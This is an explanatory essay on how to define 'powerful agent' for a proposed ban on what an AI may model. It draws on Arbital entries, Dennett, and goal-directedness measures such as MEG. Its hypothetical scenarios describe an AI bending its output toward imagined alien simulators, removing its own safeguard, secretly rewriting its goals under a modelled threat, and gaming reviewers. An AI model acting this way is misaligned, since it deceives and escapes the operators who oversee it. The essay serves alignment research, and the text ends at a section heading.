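# How to define "powerful agent" for a ban on what an AI may model

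## What a modelling ban is and why its target needs a definition

A modelling ban is a rule that forbids an AI system to model some class of things in enough detail to predict closely what they will do. The system may know that the things exist, and the ban may allow it a rough model of them. A few writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, have proposed such a rule for very capable systems. They worry most about other powerful agents, meaning minds capable enough that an accurate model of one could sway the system that holds the model. To enforce the rule, someone has to say which things it covers, and "powerful agent" has no agreed meaning.

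Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, named the general idea epistemic exclusion. In a short wiki entry, *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), he defined it as a hypothetical limitation that keeps an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets it model that part only with a restricted model class (a fixed set of crude models). For example, a traffic planner under such a limit might predict commuters from hourly averages and never from what any driver wants. If the AI can inspect and rewrite itself, it must also not want the missing model, or it may restore it. An exclusion that survives this self-inspection is called reflectively stable.

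Even a small exclusion is hard because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how anyone would build an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. The electricity meter and the delivery van both carry information about the basement, so an AI under pressure to predict them will tend to build something that is not technically a model of the basement but does the same job. His second example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits add up to 9, which shows that 333 is divisible by 9. Does the mathematician have to forget that trick whenever 333 comes up? And what happens when somebody asks for 3 times (100 + 10 + 1)? A ban that only names its target will therefore miss substitutes that do the same job, so a usable definition has to identify the target by what it does.

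### The behaviorist genie

The most developed version of the ban concerns minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes a genie that may model minds only through an approved set of models. The name alludes to psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided discussing what happens inside the mind. A behaviorist genie could be excellent at working with materials and machines but poor at understanding people.

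A modelling ban is attractive because it might ease several problems at once. An AI with no detailed model of its programmers would find it hard to manipulate them. It would be less likely to commit what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime, simulating a person so faithfully that the simulation is itself a being that can be wronged. It would also avoid modelling hostile superintelligences, minds far beyond the human level, that might exist elsewhere in the universe.

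Arbital sketches two ways to build a modelling ban. In the first, the AI detects internally when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds, and routes it to the approved models. In the second, designers use only algorithms they understand, rule out self-improvement, and shape the system so that it never gets good at predicting people. The first design needs a reliable signal every time the AI tries to model a human, including when it models something that humans partly affect, such as the price of copper or the state of most rivers. The second could rely on human monitors to approve each new subject, but in the entry's example the AI opens a new human-modelling domain every second, which would require 86,400 approvals a day.

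In a comment that Arbital prints under the entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone would accept such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety. He also doubted that the ban would help much, because an AI that is safe only while it does not think about people has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in another way. The entry itself concedes part of this, since an AI that cannot study minds also cannot use the obvious means of learning what its users value. The objection about lost efficacy is much weaker against a ban on modelling distant aliens, which would remove very little that users would want.

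### Terms, with a thermostat and a chess program

In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. This includes a thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches a heater, and a chess program, which reads a position and picks a move. Much of the difficulty in defining the ban comes from deciding how much more the definition should require.

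A policy is a rule that specifies what an entity does, or with what probability, in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and change nothing in between. The chess program's policy assigns a move to every possible position, or a probability to every legal move if the program varies its play.

A goal is the supposed purpose of a behaviour, and a utility function states a candidate goal by giving each outcome a number. For the thermostat, it could be U(T) = −|T − 20|, where T is the room's temperature, so a room at 18 degrees scores −2 and a room at 20.5 scores −0.5. For chess, it is usually 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Neither formula has to appear inside the device. An observer can write a utility function for anything, even a falling stone, but the function may not explain what the thing does. Goal-directedness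 is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains an entity's behaviour.

The other terms belong to the modeller, the AI that the ban binds. Its prior is the set of weights it gives to hypotheses before it sees evidence. Suppose chess moves reach it over a wire, and it starts with a weight of 0.7 on "a program sends these" and 0.3 on "a person does". A reply then arrives within a second. If a program would answer that fast with probability 0.9 and a person with probability 0.1, the products are 0.63 and 0.03, and the modeller should now favour the program by 21 to 1. A ban could act at this point by setting the weight on "a person" to zero. No evidence would ever bring the hypothesis back, because zero times anything is zero, and the modeller would have to explain every human blunder as the work of a peculiar program. (The malign-prior argument, which holds that a powerful reasoner's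 prior may itself give outside agents a hold on it, starts from the same arithmetic.)

A filter removes or blocks training data, queries or outputs, such as a script that deletes chess games from a model's training text. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. For example, a developer might train a probe to detect whether the network is representing an opponent's next move. A person must first supply the boundary that either tool learns or applies.

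### The box built by hostile aliens

The main motivating case for the ban involves an AI that cares about what causes its inputs. A system meant to do what its programmers intend must care about this, because it has to consider the people typing as well as their keystrokes. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in March 2016, explains how caring about the causes of its inputs makes the system vulnerable to attack.

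The AI considers that its inputs may come from a simulation built by hostile aliens who foresaw that AIs of its kind would exist. The aliens could run many copies of the AI, each with the same inputs as the original, and it couldn't tell by introspection which one it is. If there are one original and a million copies, and the AI is equally likely to be any of them, its chance of being the original is 1 in 1,000,001.

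Next, the AI works out what the builders of the box want. They control everything in the box, including how well the AI's goals are met there. They could therefore give it the worst possible result for any output that lacks a feature they choose, such as a passage of text that influences human operators in a certain direction.

The AI then compares its options. Suppose an honest output has a utility of 1 on Earth and 0 in the box, while an altered output has 0.9 on Earth and 1 in the box. If p is the probability of being in the box, the expected utility (the average over both cases, weighted by probability) is 1 − p for the honest output and 0.9 + 0.1p for the altered one. The altered output has the higher expected utility when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A moderate suspicion that it is in the aliens' box is therefore enough to make the AI alter its output, if complying loses little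 utility on Earth and the AI has a detailed idea of what compliance would involve. The operators on Earth then receive an output designed to please the aliens.

This can happen even if no aliens exist because, as Arbital points out, the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligence. The aliens would prefer that the AI merely expect the copies, since they then wouldn't have to run any. The entry gives three conditions for the attack. First, the AI reasons about the causes of its inputs. Second, it models distant superintelligences as caring about what happens here and as making choices knowing that its model of them will mirror those choices. Third, beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its preferences. A modelling ban removes only the second condition.

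The idea of swaying an AI with simulations is older than these entries. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The roles were the other way round in his version, with a friendly AI using simulations to restrain an unfriendly one.

Commenters under the entry dispute how serious the threat is. One argues that an AI that is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation has failed to learn, because it should draw the general lesson after its hundredth wrong prediction. Another replies that the aliens may really be running a million copies, in which case the belief is correct and no procedure for removing errors would remove it. That seems right if the AI counts every copy as equally likely to be itself, an assumption the critic also rejects. These are all arguments, and no one in the exchange reports an AI system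 that behaved this way.

### Why "powerful agent" cannot stay informal

If the ban covered only distant aliens, a rough definition of "powerful agent" might be enough. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* observes that no known task requires a limited AI to think about distant aliens, and proposes designing the first such AI not to think about aliens at all. Since no aliens are visible, leaving them out should have little effect on the rest of the AI's model of the world, except on questions such as why the sky looks empty.

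But what makes the aliens dangerous is that they want something, can act on it and can anticipate the modeller, and things on Earth may fit that description too. The two running examples already pull the words apart. A chess program can beat every human alive and do nothing else. A thermostat on a reactor's cooling system has no skill worth mentioning, and a great deal depends on it. "Powerful" could refer to the skill or to the reach. Six kinds of entity are in serious dispute:

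- AI systems are the plainest candidates, since the simulated superintelligence is one, but a spam filter is an AI system too, and a modeller that could not predict ordinary software would be of little use on a computer network.
- Companies have managers who plan years ahead and study how to outwit rivals, yet every act of a company is the act of some employee, and nobody can forecast steel prices without a model of steelmakers.
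- States command armies and can reward or punish whoever runs the modeller, but a ban on modelling them would take most of history and all of diplomacy with it.
- Markets react to predictions about them and draw on more information than any trader holds, though there may be no outcome that a market as a whole can be said to want.
- Evolution has produced eyes and brains that look like the work of a designer, but it has no foresight and cannot respond to being modelled.
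- Characters in a story can be cunning, and to continue a cunning character's speech the modeller has to produce cunning thoughts, yet the character owns nothing and can do nothing outside the text.

An engineer writing a filter needs a yes or no for each of these. Without a stated rule, whoever labels the training examples will make one up, and it will probably change from day to day.

### Whether the AI would remove the ban

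Even with a good definition, a capable AI might not put up with the ban. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* uses a story to argue that it would not. Developers build an AI that values human beings and block it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an adversary whose real nature they cannot establish, and sees that it has a similar problem, because it must verify for itself that its makers are the humans they appear to be. While working on this, it notices that its thoughts stall whenever they turn to distant superintelligences. Its makers may have installed the block to protect it, but it is also possible that aliens have already compromised it, installed the block to cover their tracks, and are now posing as humanity. Because the AI cares about the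 real humans, it feels bound to rule this out, so it removes the block.

The post acknowledges that this is one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. The scenario requires an AI that can examine and rewrite its own workings. The second kind of behaviorist genie, which uses known algorithms and doesn't improve itself, is meant to lack that ability. The objection is strong against an AI that has it, because the AI's good values drive it to remove the safeguard. This is another reason the safeguard would need to be reflectively stable. A comment under Arbital's entry on the hostile simulators argues more bluntly that if humans can think of these scenarios, trying to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering them looks futile.

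Yudkowsky gave a partial answer to this in 2015. How good an exclusion has to be in practice depends on its purpose, and it need not combine perfect prediction of everything else with perfect ignorance of the target. In the case of the box, the modeller can know that aliens are possible and even estimate how common they are, provided it never works out what they would demand, because without a demand there is nothing to comply with. This tolerance for leaks makes the basement problem less daunting, but it doesn't help against an AI that sets out to dismantle the ban.

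When Yudkowsky wrote his entry, nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. Nobody appears to have built or tested one since, at least under that name.

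## Deciding what the ban must prevent and whether to list the forbidden or the allowed

Yudkowsky suggested that an exclusion only has to be good enough for its purpose. If so, whoever drafts a modelling ban has to settle its purpose before choosing a test. Writers on the subject worry about three harms, each of which makes different things dangerous to model. A modelled mind may steer the modeller by threats or bargains, a detailed model of the operators may let the modeller manipulate them, and a simulated mind may itself be someone who can be wronged.

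### Threats that need no message

In ordinary life, a threat has to reach its victim to work. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) pointed out that carrying out a threat often hurts the threatener too, so the threatener gains only if the victim hears of it and gives in. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the family. Schelling raised the perhaps impractical idea of a law confining the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, leaving the kidnapper with nobody to bargain with.

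An AI that models a threatener well enough can work out the threat without receiving it. In Arbital's example, an AI models a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips. The AI concludes that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI immediately rewrites its own utility function to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay on how very capable AIs might bargain, proposes a solution that works only if each side can settle its own commitments without imagining the other so accurately that the other can threaten it.

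A modelling ban therefore works like the confinement of the relatives and has the same weakness. As Schelling stressed, ignorance protects the victim only if the threatener knows about it before committing to the threat. A distant alien would have to realise that AIs of this kind don't model aliens, and that it would gain nothing by simulating these AIs. A company or a state on Earth can send the AI an email, so against them the ban stops only the demands that the AI would have worked out for itself.

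Some things can hurt the modeller but can't threaten it. A hurricane may destroy the data centre, but the modeller can safely predict it in every detail, because the hurricane will take the same path whatever the modeller does. A threat has the form "if you do X, I will do Y". To make one, an entity must represent the modeller well enough to tell whether it has done X, and must choose Y for its effect on the modeller's decision. A spam filter meets only the first condition. It reads the modeller's emails and blocks some of them, but not to change what the modeller writes next.

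This reasoning supplies one part of a definition. Arbital's entries don't define "powerful agent", but an illustrative draft rule could cover an entity if its goals predict its behaviour, it adapts when its actions have different effects, its power exceeds a threshold, and it could represent the modeller and act to influence the modeller. The last condition says "could" because an entity that has never heard of the modeller may learn of it later. The entity, like the aliens with the box, needn't exist, as long as the modeller thinks there is a serious chance that it does.

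Arbital also describes a more direct danger, in which a simulated superintelligence takes over the system running it. A commenter on the entry was unworried, arguing that an AI with that much computing power will already be thinking about its own thinking. On this view, what will matter is whether the AI judges its own robustness correctly, which developers must ensure anyway. The reply was that the danger is greatest for an AI designed to hold back, because it may use only a fraction of its power while the smaller mind inside it has no such restraint. The reply is persuasive for that design, but it assumes a simulation detailed enough to act for itself, and a threat doesn't require one.

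### Operators whom the modeller understands too well

Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, explain the second harm in *Thoughts on Human Models* with an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers run it on fake city data, and the designs look good. This should reassure them more if the AI models only transit and not the people checking its work, because it would then find it hard to make a design look good without making it good. If it also models what its reviewers look for, it could optimize directly for designs that look good to them.

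Suppose one candidate design in ten is good, and the reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If they also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones, half of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned which flaws they miss and gets 80 per cent of the bad designs approved, only one approved design in nine is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that developers who keep rejecting designs and debugging the system also select, slowly, for designs that fool them, but they think this pressure is much weaker than that inside the AI's own search.

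They also argue that a system with accurate models of humans is already close in design to one that manipulates them. A commenter on their post doubted this and asked whether a police analyst who fits a simple regression to predict which crimes will get solved has nearly built a system for committing the perfect crime. The objection seems right about the regression, but it is much weaker against a model that predicts how a particular detective will react to a particular lie. A model's level of detail therefore matters as well as its subject.

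For this harm, an entity is dangerous to model if it checks, corrects or trains the modeller, regardless of its power. That includes a night-shift reviewer with no influence anywhere else, but not a foreign army that has no part in running the modeller. However, the operators are the people the modeller most needs to understand. Arbital suggests an exception that would let a behaviorist genie model some of its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate them psychologically. It doesn't say where that limit is.

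### Models that may be someone

The third harm is mindcrime, which has its own Arbital entry. The simulated person needn't be an exact copy of anyone, because an AI could treat parts of a mind abstractly and still compute the rest in enough detail to produce consciousness. Mindcrime could happen during mundane work, since even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant. The number of simulated people also has no natural limit, because an AI may consider many possible versions of each human.

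The dangerous property belongs to the model itself, whatever it models, but nobody agrees on what that property is. Phil Goetz, commenting under the entry, complains that it switches between "sentient", which covers at least all mammals, and "sapient", which he takes to mean merely intelligent. If the property is sentience, a detailed simulation of a herd of cows is also a problem.

Preventing each of the three harms would require the ban to cover a different set of the six disputed kinds of entity. The judgements about threats are provisional, because they also depend on tests of goals and power.

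| Kind of entity | Threats or bargains | Manipulation of operators | Moral harm to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Inside if the system could anticipate the modeller; a spam filter is outside | Inside if the system grades or monitors the modeller | Unknown |
| Companies | Probably inside, as whole companies | Inside if the company runs the modeller | Outside for sales figures; possibly inside for simulated staff |
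| States | Probably inside, as whole states | Inside if officials oversee the modeller | Outside for budgets; possibly inside for simulated citizens |
| Markets | Doubtful, since a market may want nothing from the modeller | Mostly outside | Outside for prices; possibly inside for simulated traders |
| Evolution | Outside, since it has no foresight | Outside | Outside for gene frequencies; possibly inside for simulated animals |
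| Characters in a story | Outside while the modeller treats them as fiction | Outside unless an operator is the original | Possibly inside if the modeller runs them in detail |

Evolution is the clearest example of the difference. It can't threaten anyone, but an AI that simulated it animal by animal might do more moral harm than one that modelled every company on Earth from its accounts. The phrase "powerful agent" fits only the threat column, so a ban written around it will do little to prevent the other two harms.

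### Forbidding agents, forbidding minds, or permitting a list

A ban on modelling powerful agents leaves the most useful work intact. The AI may still predict commuters, patients and chess programs as accurately as it can. But the definition of "powerful agent" has to be right, because the ban doesn't limit how the AI models anything the definition misses.

A ban on modelling any mind spares its drafters from having to say which minds are powerful. They still have to decide what counts as a mind, but the borderline cases are things like insects and chess programs, where a mistake is unlikely to let in a threat. However, this ban could miss groups. A company may not be a mind, so the modeller might be free to predict the company as a unit, including its threats, as long as it doesn't model any employee.

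Such a ban also makes the AI much less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that because the AI can't learn what people want, somebody has to specify each useful task exactly, without referring to human wishes. The AI might still prove theorems or manufacture things with atomic precision, but they find it unclear how anyone would use those abilities to bring about a better future.

A permit-only ban lists the types of model that the modeller may use and forbids everything else. Computer security engineers usually prefer this arrangement because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a clerk leaves an employee off the list of people allowed into a building, the employee complains that morning, but nobody may ever notice that a thief is missing from a list of people to keep out. Arbital suggests that where people approve every new subject, never approving distant superintelligences might achieve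 most of the ban's purpose, provided that nothing evades the list, even by accident. Schelling describes a human parallel, in which trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars are hard to extort with a threat about some other tariff because they have no authority to consider it.

Listing the allowed models requires a large number of approvals and rules out every useful model that nobody thought to list. The list may also permit more than intended. Arbital warns against giving blanket approval to any class of programs that is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation. Even models of gravity in a solar system aren't safe as a class, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer, and the computer could encode a person. The list therefore needs to limit the size and complexity of each type of model it permits.

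### Substitutes that do the forbidden work

All three versions face the problem that Yudkowsky raised with the basement and the number 333. Suppose an AI predicts the electricity meter of a house that draws 2 units an hour when the basement is empty and 3 when a freezer is running there. The AI has no variable labelled "basement", but it keeps a number for the household's unexplained load, which is 1 if there is a freezer and 0 if there isn't. That number is effectively a model of the basement, even though the AI built it only to predict the meter.

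The mathematician would rederive the forbidden fact about 333 even without any pressure to predict, because it follows from arithmetic that the mathematician has to keep. To protect the exclusion, someone would have to remove multiplication, remove the trick with the digits, or make the mathematician fail at the one sum in Yudkowsky's example. Either of the first two changes would destroy far more knowledge than the one forbidden fact, and the third would leave all the other ways to derive it.

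Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers add a penalty to exclude the option an AI ranks best, the next best option may be whatever most resembles it without triggering the penalty. Suppose a model of a rival firm's chief executive predicts the firm's prices correctly 95 per cent of the time, a model of "the pricing process at head office" manages 94 per cent, and industry averages manage 70 per cent. If the ban excludes the model of the chief executive, an AI seeking accuracy will choose the model of the pricing process, which may reproduce most of her reasoning.

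An AI can also learn about people from unlikely sources. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers. They expect an AI trained in an algorithmically generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

How much a substitute for a banned model matters depends on the harm the ban is meant to prevent. A substitute that reveals the same demand carries the same threat, and one that predicts what a reviewer will approve is just as useful for manipulation. For the moral harm, a substitute could be an improvement. The ban should encourage designers to replace a simulation of someone with a table of statistics that predicts their choices equally well and is not conscious. But Arbital warns that once designers block some ways of modelling humans directly, the next best model is unusually likely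 to be conscious.

A ban on threats or manipulation has to include tests of what a representation can predict, whatever its label. It also has to reduce the reward for accuracy near the target, or the search for substitutes will continue.

### How much detail to allow

Models of the same thing, such as a steelmaker, can differ greatly in detail. The least detailed contains only the firm's name and the fact that it exists. A more detailed model adds summary statistics, for example that the firm cut its prices in six of the last ten recessions. The next level predicts the firm's choices, and might predict that it would match a 5 per cent price cut within a week. The most detailed is a running simulation that steps through the directors' discussion.

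Threats become possible when the modeller can predict the firm's choices, specifically how it would respond to the modeller's own decisions. Manipulation can begin with summary statistics. If a reviewer approves 90 per cent of reports with charts and 60 per cent of those without, the modeller can start adding pointless charts without modelling the reviewer's psychology. The moral harm is most likely in a running simulation, though some models that only predict choices might also cause it if Arbital is right that a model needn't be an exact copy of anyone to be a person.

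A ban on modelling powerful agents would allow statistics about the entities it covers but forbid modelling their choices. A ban on modelling any mind would draw that same line for every mind, with a stricter limit for the operators if the ban is also meant to prevent manipulation. A ban that permits only what it lists has no single line. Its list might include statistics about firms and a predictor of chess moves, but no open-ended simulations.

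The line between statistics and choices is blurred, because a statistic with enough conditions attached becomes a policy. "Most commuters leave between eight and nine" is harmless, but a table showing when each commuter leaves in every kind of weather is a model of individuals. To prevent threats, the ban could draw a clearer line by excluding any statistic that depends on what the modeller itself does. The modeller could still use the steelmaker's record in recessions, but not its likely response to the modeller's advice.

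### Missed agents and false alarms

Missing a dangerous agent does far more harm than a false alarm. In Arbital's blackmail case, one missed agent is enough to make the modeller change its goals and hide the change, after which the operators may have no chance to correct it. A false alarm makes one prediction worse. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, expected harm is lowest when the ban restricts anything with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a dangerous agent.

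*Nonperson Predicates* takes this asymmetry to its limit for the moral harm by allowing false alarms but no misses. Its test must return 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A test that always returned 1 would qualify but would stop all work, so Arbital adds that a useful test must return 0 for some complex programs, including acceptable models of humans.

False alarms also reduce safety. A modeller that can't predict a hostile state can't warn its operators of an attack, and one that can't predict a fraudulent company may help it by accident. A permit-only ban is therefore easier to justify for distant aliens than for things on Earth, where a narrower definition would preserve more of the useful predictions.

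The modeller is also limited in how it can apply any of these tests. Bogdan Butnaru, commenting under Arbital's entry on mindcrime, points out that a test for persons mustn't create one while it runs. If the test runs a program to find out whether the program is conscious, the harm may already have happened before the answer arrives. Likewise, a modeller that decides whether an entity is a threat by working out in detail what it would demand has already built the model that the ban forbids. The modeller would have to decide from cruder information, or someone else would have to run the test.

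## Testing whether a goal predicts the entity's behaviour

The draft rule's first condition is that an entity's goals predict its behaviour. People use this test all the time. For example, a driver who sees a man running for a bus expects him to change direction if the bus does. An engineer writing a ban needs a stricter test, because it has to produce a number and work on steelmakers and spam filters as well as people.

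### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the state of every component. An observer taking the design stance follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks down. The best chess computers of the time were already too complicated for either method, so a human opponent did better to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move given the goal of winning and the position on the board.

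A decade later, Dennett (1981) set out the method in steps in *True Believers*. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants based on those beliefs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, the observer can predict that it will go to the cheese without studying mazes or mouse brains.

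The method works too widely to define a ban on its own. Dennett's examples include clams, thermostats, and apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician explaining how to protect a water pump once told him that lightning always "wants" the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. A ban on modelling everything that people can usefully describe this way would cover the weather, so the test has to measure how much attributing a goal to an entity improves predictions of its behaviour.

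The test also has to specify what goal-based predictions are compared with, and that comparison must stay the same however capable the modeller becomes. In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of somebody trying to predict it, and that the observer can switch strategies at will. If a ban covered whatever the modeller predicts best by ascribing goals, the modeller would need goals to predict fewer things as it got better at physics and at reading programs. The ban would then shrink just as the modeller became able to simulate a rival in detail.

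### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which stance to take towards a system. An observer can describe any system either as a device, directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that its outputs serve. The observer watches a sequence of the system's inputs and outputs and calculates which description fits better.

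To do this, the observer builds two mixtures, which are weighted collections of hypotheses. The device mixture contains input-output rules. The agent mixture contains goals, each with a policy that takes one of the best actions for that goal most of the time and makes a mistake with some probability ε. Each mixture gives the observed behaviour a probability, namely the weighted average of what its members predicted. The two mixtures start with a prior of ½ each, so Bayes' rule reduces to

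P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A and D are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture gave to the behaviour. If the agent mixture gave it 0.03 and the device mixture 0.01, the probability of an agent is 0.75.

The weights inside each mixture favour simple hypotheses. In the theoretical version, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. But one of those programs is a general-purpose planner that accepts any goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the planner's fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues propose a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This can overcorrect, because the scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, and everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest cutting the weight of a goal that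 takes ℓ bits to describe from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ).

They illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict more easily. Describing the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves takes a huge list of numbers if it is treated as a device, but only a few words ("it wants to win at Go") if it is treated as an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description ("if it is cold, heat") and the agent description ("keep the room near the setting") are about equally short.

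In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the cell in front of the triangle and its last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, so there are 4^24, or about 10^14, possible rules. The agent mixture contained just four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives each description's score, −ln(probability), in nats. A lower score means a better fit, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

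| Behaviour of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
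| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

These classifications mostly match what a person would say. The triangle that switched goals counted as an agent only because the agent mixture allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its score as an agent was 92.1, which was worse than its score as a device, so it would have been classified as a device.

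Two of the results matter for a ban. The calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 for the direct trip to the magenta balloon, but by nearly 100,000 to 1 for the clumsy trip to the blue one. Orseau and colleagues attribute the higher odds to the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, though a longer trip also gives the observer more steps to learn from. In the random case, the calculation gave "device" a probability of 0.92. Guessing at random among four moves would have given a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is lower than that of either description. Neither description explained the behaviour, but the calculation can only divide probability between the two.

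A further problem would appear if the agent mixture contained every possible goal instead of a short list. It would then include a goal that rewards exactly the squares on the observed path, and anything looks like an agent with such a goal. The reduced weight of 2^(−2ℓ) limits the influence of these tailor-made goals, but there is no principled reason to choose that reduction over a larger or smaller one, and it also penalises real goals that are complicated. A goal that rewards every outcome equally doesn't seem to create the same problem. It makes every action a best action, and the formula divides the probability evenly among best actions, so the goal predicts no better than chance.

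The treatment of mistakes is a more serious weakness. An average chess player is trying to win, even against a grandmaster who will beat her every time. She misses deep traps but rarely gives away her queen for nothing, whereas an agent in this mixture errs by picking evenly among all the inferior moves. The player may also have false beliefs about the position and play sensibly given those beliefs. A test built this way could miss entities of moderate ability.

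*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes to check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its holding beliefs about things it can't see and acting optimally on those beliefs, instead of comparing competing predictions. That would handle false beliefs well, but it requires a full description of the system's internal workings. An engineer may have one for a small program, but nobody has one for a foreign ministry.

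### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a candidate goal predicts an entity's choices than an even guess among its options would. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and express it in nats. The even-guess baseline stays the same as the modeller becomes more capable, so a ban that used MEG would not shrink the way Dennett's version would.

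In slightly simplified notation, for an entity with policy π and a candidate utility function U,

MEG(π, U) = max over q in Q(U) of E_π[ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the entity's decisions. In each one, s is what the entity observes, d is what it chooses and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over the entity's actual behaviour. Q(U) is a set of predictions, one for each average level of utility that an entity could achieve. Each prediction is the most random (maximum-entropy) policy that achieves its level, so it relies on no assumption about the entity except how well it does. Because the set covers every level of success, an entity that achieves little utility can still score above zero.

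The standard example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which, and it makes a single move. The candidate goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

For a single choice, each prediction in Q(U) gives an option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is that option's expected utility and β is a number expressing how reliably the mouse serves the goal. The predicted chance of going to the cheese is therefore e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). At β = 0 this is one half, and it approaches 1 as β grows. The best prediction for this mouse has β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is

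0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

and an even guess scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is MEG, which comes to 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so its average log-probability is 0 and its MEG is 0.69. One that tosses a coin scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties a drafter would want. First, the units of utility make no difference. Scoring the cheese at +10 instead of +1 leaves the result unchanged because β shrinks to match. A more obvious method, which fixes β at 1, would rate the perfect mouse as more goal-directed if someone doubled the utilities. Second, MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln n over all the decisions. Third, an entity that can't affect whether a goal is met scores zero for that goal. All its policies achieve the same average utility, so the prediction from the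 goal is the most random policy, an even guess, which is no better than the even guess MEG uses as its baseline. This third property matters when critics test the measure on odd cases.

### Why a fixed cut-off favours the busy

The upper limit grows with the number of decisions. If the 80 per cent mouse makes 100 independent choices of this kind, its MEG is about 19 nats, although its preference for cheese is no stronger than before. Suppose a ban treated anything above 5 nats as goal-directed. The 80 per cent mouse would pass that threshold on its 26th choice, but a mouse with only one choice could not reach it even by behaving perfectly.

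The same thing happens with machines. A chess program that makes 40 moves, with about 30 legal options each, can score at most 40 × ln 30, or 136 nats. A thermostat that chooses between on and off every minute can score up to 998 nats a day. With a fixed cut-off, the entities that make the most decisions would count as the most goal-directed, and a government that makes three major decisions a year would rank near the bottom.

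One remedy is to divide the score by its upper limit. The 80 per cent mouse's share of the limit is then 0.19 / 0.69, or 28 per cent, however many choices it makes. But the total in nats still matters, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A mouse that chooses by coin toss has a one-in-eight chance of going to the cheese three times in a row, and a tester who saw only those three choices would estimate its share at 100 per cent. A sensible rule would therefore set minimums for both the share and the total.

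Dividing still leaves the problem of defining what counts as a decision. A steelmaker could be said to decide its prices once a quarter, or to decide every morning to leave them unchanged. Counting daily adds many easily predicted non-events, which may change both figures.

### When nobody knows the goal

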